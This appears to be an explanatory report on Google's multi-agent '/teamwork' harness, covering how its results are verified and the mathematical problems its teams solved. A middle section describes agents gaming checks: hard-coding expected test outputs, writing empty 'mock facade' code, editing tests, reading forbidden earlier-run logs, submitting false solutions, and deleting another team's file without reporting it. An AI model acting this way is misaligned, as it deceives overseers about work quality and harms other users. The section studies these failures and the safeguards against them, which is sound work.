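
Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Leiphone describes a Lean proof of the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's covering conjecture. It was produced with an experimental Google harness, and Google has not explicitly described the work as a standard /teamwork run. The theorem is that any convex solid (one without dents or holes) can be covered by eight smaller, unrotated copies of itself. The Lean project has 34 files and 13,725 lines, and leaves no step unproved.

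If the person or agent translating that theorem had forgotten to require that the copies be smaller than the original, one full-size copy would cover the solid, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of a worthless theorem.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. Lean's natural numbers do not include negative numbers, so 2 − 3 equals 0 in that system, and a formula containing a subtraction may not mean what it does on paper. A definition in another file may also differ slightly from the textbook one. All the agents work from the same formal statement, so if that statement is wrong, 30 of them could all prove the wrong theorem.

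Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof. A mathematician can read the theorem and the definitions it relies on, and leave most of the 13,725 lines to Lean. The proof's assumptions are also worth checking, because Lean lets users add their own axioms and write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, including any use of "sorry".

The larger limitation is that somebody has to formalise a proof before Lean can check it. In its August summary of seven solved problems, Google mentioned Lean verification only for Knuth's cycles conjecture. Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new or interesting.

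### Test suites

Most software has no proof of correctness, so programmers run it on a set of inputs and compare the output with what they expect. These tests can catch a crash or a wrong answer on those inputs, but they show much less about all the others. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, 200 random tests will miss it about 82% of the time. Good test writers therefore choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble, such as the night the clocks go back in the river project, but they can miss cases they don't think of.

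Testing is easier when a team is rewriting an existing program, because the old version can supply the expected output for any input. The team can then run far more tests than anyone would write by hand. But a faithful copy also reproduces the old program's bugs.

There was another gap in the checking of the team's Rust rewrite of the video decoder libgav1. Its output matched the original's bit for bit, but comparing outputs could not reveal how fast it ran. KIberblick reports that the first version was four times slower than the original, which is a serious fault in a video decoder.

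Tests also do not show where the code came from. A team could copy most of a program from a public library and pass every test. Whether this is a problem depends on what the user wants, so /teamwork has three verification modes, according to Leiphone. Development allows ordinary reuse of code, Demo limits outside code in the core of the program, and Benchmark requires the team to write its own implementation and checks it strictly. A company that only needs working software would probably be better off with Development, since a library that thousands of people use is often safer than new code. Benchmark makes more sense for finding out what the agents can do.

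### Hardware counters

Processors have built-in counters for events such as clock cycles, completed instructions and failed attempts to find data in fast memory. Programmers use them, often through profiling tools, to find the slow parts of a program.

With profiling tools and a speed target, the agents working on libgav1 made the Rust version 20 to 30% faster than the original. They could evidently write fast code, but no check had rejected slow code earlier in the project.

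Measuring speed doesn't show whether the output is correct. A decoder that skips half the frames might be very fast, so the team needs to rerun the tests after every improvement.

Measurements also vary from run to run, which can mislead a team that compares many versions. Suppose 30 versions are equally fast, but their measured speeds vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2%. The version that appears fastest will typically look about 4% faster than the average by luck. Measuring that version again, preferably on several machines and with different videos, would expose most of this false improvement.

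### Review by other agents

Some faults, such as a design that will be difficult to maintain or a gap in a proof written in prose, are hard for a program to catch. /teamwork leaves these to agents like the Critic. A reviewing agent can raise almost any kind of objection and explain what is wrong, which helps the Worker more than a failed test with no explanation.

A Critic's approval is much harder to interpret than Lean's. A researcher could estimate how often a Critic misses errors by planting some in the work it checks. If it caught 49 out of 50, its estimated miss rate would be 2%, but with so few examples the true rate could easily be 5% or more. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones the model makes.

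An objection is much more useful when the agent can turn it into an outside test, because anyone can repeat the test without trusting the agent's judgement. In the river project, the Challenger made up a file that exposed the lost reading.

### Simulators and the molecular-structure project

A simulator calculates what would happen if a proposed solution were correct, so the team can compare the result with real measurements. Simulators have errors. Even the processor simulator that Google's agents built, which was meant to match a chip's timing cycle by cycle, was off by 0.71%. If two solutions lead to the same prediction, the team cannot use a simulator to tell them apart.

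Leiphone reports that 30 agents in Google's chemistry project worked out molecular structures from complex nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra with the help of a "physically constrained" simulator. Their reported top-1 exact match was 95%, meaning the team's first choice was exactly the right structure 95% of the time.

Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* calls the NMR spectrum a chemist's most common analytical input. To record one, a chemist puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and exposes it to radio waves. The nuclei of some atoms, including ordinary hydrogen and one form of carbon, respond at frequencies that depend slightly on the atoms around them. The spectrum is a graph of these responses, so the position of a peak, called its chemical shift, gives information about the atom's surroundings. In a hydrogen spectrum, the area under a peak shows how many hydrogen atoms contribute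 to it, and the way it splits into smaller peaks often shows how many hydrogens are on neighbouring atoms.

Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen. The hydrogens in ethanol have three kinds of surroundings, so they give three groups of peaks, with areas in the ratio 3:2:1. In dimethyl ether, all six hydrogens have the same surroundings and give a single peak, so a chemist who sees one peak can rule out ethanol.

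Predicting a spectrum from a known structure is fairly straightforward. Chemists usually need to solve the inverse problem of finding the structure from a spectrum. For molecules with up to 40 non-hydrogen atoms, researchers at Stanford estimate that there are more than 10³⁵ theoretically possible structures, far too many to try one by one.

With a simulator, agents can search for the structure. They use the peaks to propose a plausible one, calculate its spectrum, compare it with the measured spectrum and try again. The comparison can also guide the search before a structure is complete. *MAST* (2026) uses this idea in a program that generates molecules to fit a spectrum. The program scores how well candidates match the spectrum and spends more of its computation on promising partial structures.

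"Physically constrained" presumably means that the predictions have to obey known physical rules as well as fit patterns in data. This should rule out some impossible structures, but it would not make the predictions exact. Suppose one candidate's predicted carbon shifts differ from the measured ones by an average of 1.2 parts per million (the unit chemists use for shifts), and another's by 1.5. If the simulator's predictions are typically off by 2 parts per million, the first candidate's better score is weak evidence that it is the correct structure.

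Some molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms give the same spectrum in an ordinary NMR experiment, so even a perfect simulator could not distinguish the correct form from its mirror image.

An "exact match" can require only the right connections between atoms, or also the right three-dimensional arrangement, called stereochemistry. *A large-scale foundation model enables simulation-to-real adaptation* (2026) tested a model called UltraNMR on finding the right molecule in a library of candidates. Its first choice was right 43.2% of the time when only the connections had to match, and 15.5% when the stereochemistry had to match too. Google's 95% would be much more impressive under the stricter definition.

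The choice of molecules can make an even larger difference, but Leiphone's summary of the result does not name the dataset or any methods that Google compared its team with. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest comparison, a single agent built from an existing language model with tools for processing spectra, tables of chemical shifts and checks on its answers. The agent's first choice was right for 71% of the molecules in one dataset, compared with 66% for graduate students, and it scored 80% and 20% on two other datasets. A score of 95% would be a solid improvement on molecules like those in the 80% dataset and an extraordinary one on molecules like those in the 20% dataset.

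The information given to the agents also matters. *Atomic Diffusion Models for Small Molecule Structure Elucidation from NMR Spectra* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that receives the chemical formula along with the spectrum. Stanford's prototype has to work out the formula as well as the structure, and it included the right structure among its first 15 guesses 60.4% of the time. Knowing the formula can eliminate most of the search. For example, the only ordinary molecules with two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen are ethanol and dimethyl ether.

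Finding a match would be much easier than in a laboratory if the test spectra were calculated instead of measured, especially if they came from the same simulator that the agents used. Real samples can contain impurities, and the peaks in their spectra can overlap.

Even if the 95% holds for real samples, about one answer in 20 would be wrong, and a chemist with an unknown molecule would have no known answers to check against. Running the simulator again would not help much, because it may already have given the wrong structure a good score. A separate measurement, such as mass spectrometry, might help. It can determine a molecule's mass very precisely and rule out structures with the wrong formula, although mass alone would not distinguish ethanol from dimethyl ether, which have the same formula.

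## How do agents fake success, and what is done about it?

An agent that can read a test can produce a wrong answer that passes every time, even if the test catches 98% of honest mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. The agent need not intend to deceive. Training rewards a model for a high score, so it also reinforces any trick that earns the score as reliably as the real work.

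Suppose that 5% of attempts at a hard task succeed, 2% are fakes that pass the test, and the test rejects the rest. Then two out of every seven accepted answers, or about 29%, are fake. If a harder task cuts the success rate to 0.5% and the rate of faking stays the same, 80% of accepted answers are fake.

### What Google has reported

The first time one of Google's agent teams produced a complete operating system, it finished suspiciously quickly. Google found that the agents had been consulting conversations from earlier runs, which its staff had forgotten to clear. Google added safeguards and started a fresh run, which built the system the company presented in May.

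Google called this cheating, but the agents may have had no way of knowing that the old conversations were off limits. /teamwork depends on agents reading what other agents have left. Explorers study earlier logs, and a new Orchestrator continues from its predecessor's files. The copied operating system may also have worked well, but copying it spoiled the demonstration, because Google wanted to show that a team could build the system from scratch.

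Google describes two other tricks as notorious habits of language models when a task is too hard. A model may hard-code a test's expected output, which means writing the answers into the program instead of computing them. Or it may write an empty shell (Google's term is "mock facade"), which has the right outward form but none of the logic. In the invented river project, where the program has to mark readings from faulty gauges, the two might look like this:

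```
# Hard-coded: the program contains the answers to the test
known_faults = [(gauge 7, 2 March 2011, 14:00), ... seven more]
is_faulty(gauge, time, level):
    return whether (gauge, time) is in known_faults

# Empty shell: the program never examines anything
is_faulty(gauge, time, level):
    return no
```

The river group's brief required agreement with its staff on at least 190 of 200 readings. The hard-coded version gets all 200 right. If eight of the readings are faulty, the empty shell gets the other 192 right, so it passes too. Both would be useless on the rest of the archive.

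In a September 2026 Google DeepMind case study, described by the technology site tbreak, 100 Antigravity agents worked on mathematics problems. Some submitted false solutions, and others reported them.

### How often the models do it

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model behind the recent /teamwork results in software. It treats this kind of behaviour as a safety issue and includes "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" in its assessment of alignment, which is whether a model does what its developers intend.

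The best figures on how often models cheat come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. The worst score was 62.8%, by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the best was 0.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

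In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent would have received full marks on a test that measured only free space.

These scores are for models working without /teamwork's safeguards, and Faisal notes that the margins of error are wide. They also don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary assignments, which may offer fewer opportunities. But even a low rate matters in a large team. If each of the 93 subagents in the operating-system run had an independent 1% chance of faking its part, the chance of at least one fake would be 1 − 0.99⁹³, or about 61%.

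### Fixing the rules at the start

Leiphone reports that /teamwork sets its acceptance rules when a project begins, which prevents a team from lowering the standard later. If the river group's detector agreed with the staff on only 183 readings after two days, a team that could choose its own target might decide that was close enough.

A fixed rule can still be a bad one, as the empty shell shows. The river group could instead require the detector to find at least seven of the eight faulty readings and wrongly mark at most ten of the others. The empty shell would then fail, but the hard-coded list would still pass.

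In its advice on testing AI models, NIST, the US standards agency, says a scoring method must capture what the evaluator wants and resist gaming by the model. The new rule better captures what the group wants but is no harder to game. To make gaming harder, the group could keep 40 other readings, half of them faulty, on a computer that the agents cannot reach. The hard-coded list would contain none of these faults, so it would get 20 of the 40 right, no better than tossing a coin. A user can add a hidden test like this without any special feature in /teamwork.

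### Protecting the tests

An agent whose program fails a test can fix the program or change the test, and changing the test is often easier. /teamwork's rules forbid Workers from changing the test.

KIberblick describes stricter rules in Rewrite, the pattern for translating large programs, which Google had announced but not yet released in November. The team has to run the new program against the old program's original, unaltered tests. It may also start on a module only when the modules it depends on compile, meaning they can be turned into a program the computer can run. This is supposed to stop agents from filling gaps with placeholders. The order of work can't do that by itself, because placeholders usually compile too, so the original tests have to expose them.

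How well this works depends on how Google enforces it. If "do not alter the tests" is just a line in a Worker's instructions, it protects the tests only as long as the Worker follows it. KIberblick suggests making test files read-only or having reviewers check any change to them separately. A user could also keep a master copy of the tests outside the agents' workspace and run the finished program against it, so that an agent's changes to its own copy wouldn't affect the result.

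Protected tests do nothing about hard-coding, though. The hard-coded river detector passes the original tests without touching them.

### What the Auditor looks for

Google addresses hard-coding with the Auditor, which uses static analysis to look for signs of cheating in the code without running it. It does this whether or not the program gives correct answers, so a detector that gets all 200 readings right can still fail the audit.

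Google does not list the signs, but an obvious one in the two fake detectors is that neither uses the water level. An analysis program could find this automatically and also search the code for values that match the test's expected answers.

Signs like these are not proof. The real river program might have a good reason to include a table of fixed values in its code, such as a list of the dates on which the clocks change. Rejecting every such table would block honest work, so in /teamwork another agent decides which tables are legitimate.

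A fake can also become harder to spot. For example, the hard-coded detector could read the water level, do a pointless calculation with it and then return the stored answer. If the Auditor explains why it rejected a Worker's code, the explanation might help the Worker fix the code or write a better fake.

The final audit is compulsory, so a team cannot skip it even when all its tests have passed, which is when a hard-coded answer would be easiest to miss. In the example with 93 subagents, an Auditor that caught nine out of ten fakes would reduce the chance of a fake reaching the user from 61% to about 9%.

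But static analysis would probably not have caught the copied operating system, since copied code can be a genuine implementation. The Auditor also checks records of what the agents did. These could show that an agent had opened an old conversation, but only if the harness logs such actions automatically, since notes the agents write themselves might leave it out. Clearing the old conversations before the run is simpler and more reliable.

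### Deciding what counts as copying

The three verification modes differ in how much existing code a team may reuse. In Development, the river team could use one published library to read the gauge files and another to detect faults. In Demo, it could presumably still use the file reader but would have to write the fault detector itself. In Benchmark, it would have to write both.

The operating-system demonstration needed something like Benchmark because Google's claim was about how the team had produced the code. But reading last week's conversations would be sensible if a customer wanted to continue a project from that week.

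Even Benchmark mode cannot prevent a model from reusing code it learned in training, because a harness can only block access to files and websites. A model that has seen hundreds of small operating systems may reproduce parts of them without opening anything, and the records would show no copying. The mode can therefore support a claim that the team worked without outside code during the run, but not a claim that its ideas were new.

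### Which safeguards depend on another model?

Some of these safeguards work even if every agent in the team is unreliable, but others require trusting another agent instead of the Worker, and that agent may run on the same model as the Worker.

| Safeguard | What decides whether work passes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing old records | No decision needed | Staff forget, as they did in May |
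| Acceptance rules fixed at the start | A program if the rule is a number or a test, otherwise an agent | A fake meets a badly chosen rule |
| Protected tests | The test program | The code contains the expected answers |
| Static analysis | Partly a program, partly the Auditor's judgement | The Auditor misreads the signs, or the fake shows none |
| Compulsory final audit | The harness requires the audit, but an agent judges the work | The audit is careless |
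| Verification modes | Probably the auditing agents, helped by limits on access | The model reproduces code from memory |

An agent can also fake an audit. An Auditor can easily write "No problems found" after hardly reading the code, and the report would look the same if it had spent an hour on it. Requiring an audit before the team finishes guarantees a report, but not a good one. Planted fakes would test an Auditor just as planted errors would test a Critic.

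There is little direct evidence on how well the safeguards work. Google's main example is the fresh operating-system run, which succeeded after Google added them, but that is only one run. Google has not said how many fakes the Auditor finds or misses, or how often it rejects legitimate code. It also has not compared teams with and without an Auditor. In the one incident Google describes in detail, the warning sign was that the team had finished too fast.

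The evidence that particular results are genuine is much better, because it comes from outside the teams. Lean checked the Knuth proof, Google (2026) compared the processor simulator with real hardware, and the Eigen and ParlayHash projects accepted the agents' code. These checks provide little evidence of whether the Auditor works, because they don't depend on it and a team could have produced all of these results honestly without one.

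This matters most for users whose projects have no equivalent of Lean or a hardware comparison. In its May post, Google asked whether teams that work unattended would lead developers to test and verify their code less, and how to avoid that, but it did not have an answer. The river group would probably gain more from spending an afternoon judging another 40 readings by hand than from adding a second Auditor.

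## Which open mathematical problems have the teams solved?

Google's August summary credited its teams with solving seven problems. Lin and colleagues describe seven solved problems in their paper on Stellar Colosseum, the harness that became Long Proof. Five are new theorems in theoretical computer science. The others are Knuth's cycles problem and Erdős's unit-distance problem, which an OpenAI model had already solved.

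Each of the five theorems has its own paper, from July or August 2026. In four cases, a "fully automated Gemini-based agentic system" found the proof, and the authors then verified and edited it. The coreset result involved more help. Three of the theorems show that no method can do much better than existing ones, and two give better guarantees for methods that people already use.

### Private running totals

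Suppose a clinic publishes, every evening, the total number of people who have tested positive for a disease so far. If the daily counts are 3, 1, 4 and 2, the totals are 3, 4, 8 and 10. Someone who knows that a neighbour was the only person tested on the second day can tell that the neighbour tested positive, because the total rose from 3 to 4.

The clinic can prevent this by adding random noise. Differential privacy is a standard for how much noise is enough. It requires that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result only slightly. A number ε limits this change, and a smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

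The prefix-sum matrix turns the counts into totals:

```
1 0 0 0     3      3
1 1 0 0  ×  1  =   4
1 1 1 0     4      8
1 1 1 1     2     10
```

The clinic could add noise to each total, or add it to each daily count and then sum the noisy counts. It could also add noise to the figures for certain blocks of days. Each of these plans corresponds to a factorisation, a way of writing the matrix as a product A × B. B turns the counts into the figures that get the noise, and A combines the noisy figures into totals. This is a plan with blocks:

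```
   A           B
1 0 0 0     1 0 0 0    day 1
0 1 0 0  ×  1 1 0 0    days 1 and 2
0 1 1 0     0 0 1 0    day 3
0 1 0 1     0 0 1 1    days 3 and 4
```

For example, the total after day 4 is the noisy figure for days 1 and 2 plus the noisy figure for days 3 and 4.

The error depends on two numbers, s and r. The first, s, is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of B. Here it is 2, because one extra patient on day 1 raises two of the block figures by 1, and the noise has to hide that change. The second, r, measures how much noise builds up when A combines the figures. Independent errors partly cancel, so two together are typically √2 times as large as one. For this reason, r is the largest length of any row of A, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The typical error in the least accurate total is √2 × r × s / ε, so the clinic wants r × s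 to be small.

| Where the clinic adds noise | s, 4 days | r, 4 days | r × s, 4 days | r × s, n days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each daily count | 1 | 2 | 2 | √n |
| Each running total | 4 | 1 | 4 | n |
| Blocks of days | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 | roughly (log₂ n)^1.5 |

For four days, the clinic should just add noise to the daily counts. Over long periods, it is better to use blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on. Each day then belongs to roughly log₂ n blocks, and each total combines at most about log₂ n of them. A service that publishes a new total every minute for two years publishes about 2²⁰ totals, so r × s would be 1,024 with noise on every count and at most 96 with blocks.

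The open question was whether a better plan could grow more slowly than (log n)^1.5. This is hard to rule out because a plan can use fractions and negative numbers, with no limit on how many figures it uses. According to *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (2026), every plan known in July grew like (log n)^1.5, but the best general lower bound was only of order log n. A lower bound of order (log n)^1.5 was known only for plans in which A and B contain only zeros and ones.

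The agents nearly closed this gap. Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *A Near-Optimal Lower Bound for Prefix-Matrix Factorizations*, give a proof that, for some constant c and all large enough n, every factorisation satisfies

r × s ≥ c × (log n / log log n)^1.5.

The proof gives each noisy figure a score of N^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where N is the sum of the squares in the figure's column of A and L is the sum of the absolute values in its row of B. By a standard inequality, the scores add up to at most n × (r × s)^(2/3). In the block plan above, the scores are 1, 2.29, 1 and 1.59. Their sum is 5.88, which is below the limit of 4 × 2.83^(2/3) = 8.

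The harder part is to show that the costs of any plan total at least a constant times n log n / log log n. The proof calculates the cost required by patterns of length 2, 4, 8 and so on in the data, then adds up the results. Dividing by n and raising both sides to the power 1.5 gives the theorem.

Since log log n grows extremely slowly, the bound is close to what blocks achieve when n is enormous. It is much less useful at realistic sizes, because with base-2 logarithms and every constant set to 1, it improves on the old bound of log n only when n reaches roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

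Other researchers soon improved on it. Lin and colleagues shared their result with Bulanek and four co-authors, who then used an AI system from UCLA to prove a stronger bound, (log n)^1.5 / log log n. Working at the same time, Bhowmik and Hasan proved a bound without the log log n. Their result settles the question, because it shows that no plan can beat blocks by more than a constant factor. It also confirms Google's weaker bound by a different method.

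### Two more limits

Search systems often represent a query and a document as vectors, which are lists of numbers. They score a match by the inner product, multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. A single vector can poorly represent a document that covers several subjects, so some systems store many vectors per document and use the best match. This makes searching slower, so it would be convenient to replace a document's m vectors with one longer vector that gives nearly the same scores.

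An existing method does this with an error of at most ε in every score, but the new vector may need m^(C/ε²) entries, where C is a constant. In June 2026, Jayaram of Google Research proved that for some collections the exponent must grow at least like 1/ε. When ε = 0.1, 1/ε is 10 and 1/ε² is 100, so there was still a very large gap between this lower bound and the size the existing method may need.

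A month later, Jayaram, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised the lower bound to almost 1/ε² in *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity*. The new bound grows at least as fast as 1/ε^(2 − 2δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The bound holds even if an engineer chooses the vectors after seeing the whole collection.

The proof uses the table of scores for every query and document. Vectors with D entries produce a table of rank D or less, which means that every row is a combination of the same D or fewer rows. So it is enough to construct a collection whose table no low-rank table can approximate.

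Jayaram's earlier proof built such a table from a simple logical function of about 1/ε² bits. Approximating that function takes a polynomial of degree about 1/ε, and this degree becomes the exponent in the bound. The agents' proof uses a function constructed by Sherstov, which takes a polynomial of degree close to the number of bits to approximate. The new work was to turn that function into queries and documents without losing the gap between high and low scores. The resulting collection is artificial, so an ordinary document archive may well need far fewer entries.

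The other limit concerns predictions from a small number of inputs. Suppose a program can choose from 1,000 features to predict house prices but should use only 10. Finding the best 10 can take far too long, so fast algorithms use more features to match the accuracy of the best 10-feature model. The number they need depends on the condition number κ, which is large when some features nearly duplicate others. For a target of k features, the best known guarantee is about k × κ features, ignoring constants, or about 250 when k = 10 and κ = 25.

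Axiotis and Sviridenko conjectured in 2021 that no fast algorithm could replace κ with a smaller power, such as √κ, which would reduce the 250 to 50. Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*, prove this for least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. The conjecture covers a wider class of problems that includes least squares, so the same limit applies to any fast algorithm that works for the whole class.

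The theorem depends on the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, an assumption that no fast algorithm can distinguish two kinds of network. In one kind, some group of a given small size has few links to the outside. In the other, almost all the links from every group of that size lead outside.

The proof converts a network into a least-squares problem with one feature per member. If the network contains a close-knit group, a model using only that group's features fits well. If it doesn't, even a model with many more features fits noticeably worse. An algorithm that beat the conjectured limit could therefore distinguish the two kinds of network. If the hypothesis is false, this argument no longer supports the conjecture.

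### Better guarantees for known methods

Search systems and language models store huge numbers of long vectors. Engineers save space by rounding each entry to one of a limited set of values, which is called quantization. With b bits per entry, there are 2^b possible values.

Rounding works badly when a vector has one large entry and many tiny ones, because the tiny entries may all round to the same value. A random rotation helps by spreading the vector's length over all its entries. Rotating a vector of d entries in the ordinary way takes about d² steps, or a million for d = 1,024. A randomised Hadamard transform takes only about d log₂ d, or 10,000. It flips the signs of the entries at random and then multiplies by a matrix of ones and minus ones, scaled to preserve length. For d = 4, the matrix is:

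```
         1   1   1   1
1/2  ×   1  −1   1  −1
         1   1  −1  −1
         1  −1  −1   1
```

This matrix turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (½, ½, ½, ½), which has the same length but is much easier to round. By itself, it would also turn (½, ½, ½, ½) back into (1, 0, 0, 0). The random signs ensure that no vector comes out hard to round every time.

The rounding is random too. Rounding 0.3 to the nearest whole number always gives 0. If a program adds a random offset between 0 and 1 and then rounds down, 30% of the results are 1 and the rest are 0, so they average 0.3. Engineers call the offset a dither.

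A search system mostly needs the inner product of the stored vector with a query vector y. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the rounding errors, the error in the inner product is

(‖y‖ / d) × (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_d e_d),

where ‖y‖ is the length of y and the weights w come from rotating the query. Squaring the sum gives terms such as w₁²e₁² and cross terms such as w₁w₂e₁e₂. The cross terms can do a lot of damage. If 100 errors of size 1 all have the same sign, the square of their sum is 10,000, but if they are uncorrelated it averages only 100.

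Feng and colleagues' May 2026 quantizer used one offset for all the entries, so the errors could line up. They guaranteed accurate inner products by adding a second stage that rotated and rounded the error left by the first.

*Pairwise-Independent Dithering for Single-Stage Hadamard Quantization* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) shows that the second stage is unnecessary if each entry has its own offset. The method draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, V₀ and V₁, and sets the offset for entry i to the fractional part of V₀ + i × V₁. If V₀ is 0.30 and V₁ is 0.45, the first four offsets are 0.75, 0.20, 0.65 and 0.10.

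These offsets are far from fully independent, since the first two determine all the others. But any two of them are independent of each other, and each cross term involves only two errors. Every cross term therefore averages to zero. For a stored vector of length 1 and a large number of bits, the average squared error in the inner product is at most about

(3π√3 / 2) × ‖y‖² / (d × 4^b).

The constant factor in the bound on the squared error is about 8.16. It is the product of π/2, which comes from the rounding, and 3√3, which bounds the combined effect of the rotation and the query. Feng and colleagues' two-stage method had a constant of 13 × (π√3/2 + 1), or about 48.37, which is 5.93 times larger. The guarantee for the error itself improves by the square root of that, or about 2.4 times.

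The new method also saves space. A vector with 1,024 entries at 4 bits each takes 4,096 bits, and under the old guarantee it could take about 3,800 more. The gain in accuracy is harder to predict because the improvement is in the proved limit on error, and the old method's actual errors may have been well below that limit.

The work on coresets also improves the guarantee for an existing method. A coreset is a small weighted sample that can be used in place of a much larger dataset. Suppose an analyst wants to find the k-dimensional flat surface closest to millions of points. For each candidate surface, the analyst raises every point's distance from it to a power p and adds up the results. A larger p gives more weight to outliers. A strong coreset approximates this sum to within a relative error ε for every such surface, so the analyst can work with the sample alone.

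For p above 2, Woodruff and Yasuda showed in 2025 that about k^(p/2) / ε^p points are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for $\ell_p$ Subspace Approximation* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) reduces this to k^(p/2) / ε². With p = 4 and an allowed error of 10% (ε = 0.1), the new bound is 100 times smaller.

The sampling rule itself stayed the same. It thins the data in rounds, keeping each point with a probability that cannot exceed 1. The old analysis moved part of the formula outside this cap, so it counted some points as if their probability were far above 1. The new analysis keeps the cap in place and uses the fact that, for any positive y and any p above 2,

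min(1, y^(p/2)) ≤ y.

This is easy to check. If y is at least 1, the left side is 1. If y is less than 1, raising it to a power greater than 1 makes it smaller. The agents found a simple improvement that Woodruff, a leading expert on the problem who co-wrote the earlier analysis, had missed.

For 1 ≤ p < 2, the number of points falls from about k / ε^(4/p) to k / ε². This matches the known lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, unless k is very small. The proof is different and more elaborate, and Lin and colleagues credit this part to their own work, Google's system and a harness running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For p above 2, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

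### The unit-distance problem

Erdős's problem is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Squashing the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives a fifth, because the shorter diagonal also has length 1. For large n, Erdős found grids with at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. He conjectured that the exponent for the maximum number of pairs approaches 1 as n grows.

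The OpenAI model's counterexample shows that it does not. For some fixed δ above zero, infinitely many sets of points have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. A group of mathematicians simplified and verified the argument, and *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) also reported that the result was correct.

Lin and colleagues report that Google's offline run used the same approach, based on advanced number theory, and aimed for a bound of the same form with an explicit value for δ. The agents could not look up the proof, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably trained too early to have seen it, since Google already described the model as older in its operating-system post of May 19.

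But the people who set up the run knew that the conjecture was false. A team that didn't know this might have spent most of its effort trying to prove the conjecture. So the run is stronger evidence that the harness can develop a difficult argument than that it would have solved the problem first.

### Which model did the work?

Google credited all seven results to its teams paired with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Lin and colleagues say the base model for their work on open problems was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and they built the harness.

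If so, the harness deserves more credit than Google's post suggests, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to build an operating system.

The teams used newer models for the autumn results. 雷峰网 reports that the harness used for the Lean proof of Hadwiger's covering conjecture in three dimensions ran on Gemini 4 Carbon. People also contributed more to some of the work, such as the overall strategy for proving the Boolean function conjecture.

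### The score on TCS-Bench

Gemini 3.7 Flash contributed to Google's score of 71% on TCS-Bench. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from papers at STOC, FOCS and SODA, three leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Each task provides the necessary background and requires a complete proof of one theorem. The automated grader can refer to the published proof.

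Lin and colleagues report these scores on the 300 tasks:

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink alone | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro alone | 68.0% |
| Harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% |
| Harness with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% |
| Harness with both, choosing one proof per task | 71.0% |
| At least one of the two harness runs correct | 77.3% |

The two harness runs scored almost the same but often solved different problems. By these percentages, both runs solved only 95 of the 300 problems, while only one run solved another 137. To choose between the two proofs, Flash reviewed Gemini 3.1 Pro's proof eight separate times. If Flash judged it correct in at least five reviews, the harness submitted it. Otherwise, the harness submitted Flash's own proof. This method chose a correct proof for 213 of the 232 problems that at least one run had solved.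 Choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verifier solved only 64.7% of the 300, so Flash helped judge proofs as well as write them.

The lead over GPT-5.6 Pro is less certain, because it is only nine problems and the grader makes mistakes. The grader was right on more than 90% of 100 proofs labelled by experts, but its developers had tuned its instructions on the same proofs, so it may do worse on new ones. Even an error rate of 5% would mean about 15 wrong grades in 300. GPT-5.6 Pro also worked without a harness, so the comparison does not show which company's model is better at proofs.

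*FormalTCS* (2026), the paper on a rival benchmark, points out that TCS-Bench covers only part of what researchers do. The tasks come from papers published since 2020, so a model may have been trained on some of the proofs. A solver also knows from the start which statement to prove and that it is true, whereas people working on the prefix-sum matrix in July did not know whether (log n)^1.5 was the right answer.

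## What did the teams add to Knuth's cycles problem?

Other people settled Knuth's cycles conjecture in March with the help of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's agents wrote long proofs that two simpler solutions, one of them new, also work. Google nevertheless counts the conjecture among the open problems its teams solved in its August summary.

### The problem

Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, came across the problem while writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes a grid of m³ points. Each point has three coordinates, i, j and k, which are whole numbers from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, each raising a different coordinate by 1. Raising m − 1 gives 0, so a route that leaves one side of the grid comes back on the opposite side. When m = 3, the arrows from 012 (short for i = 0, j = 1, k = 2)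 lead to 112, 022 and 010.

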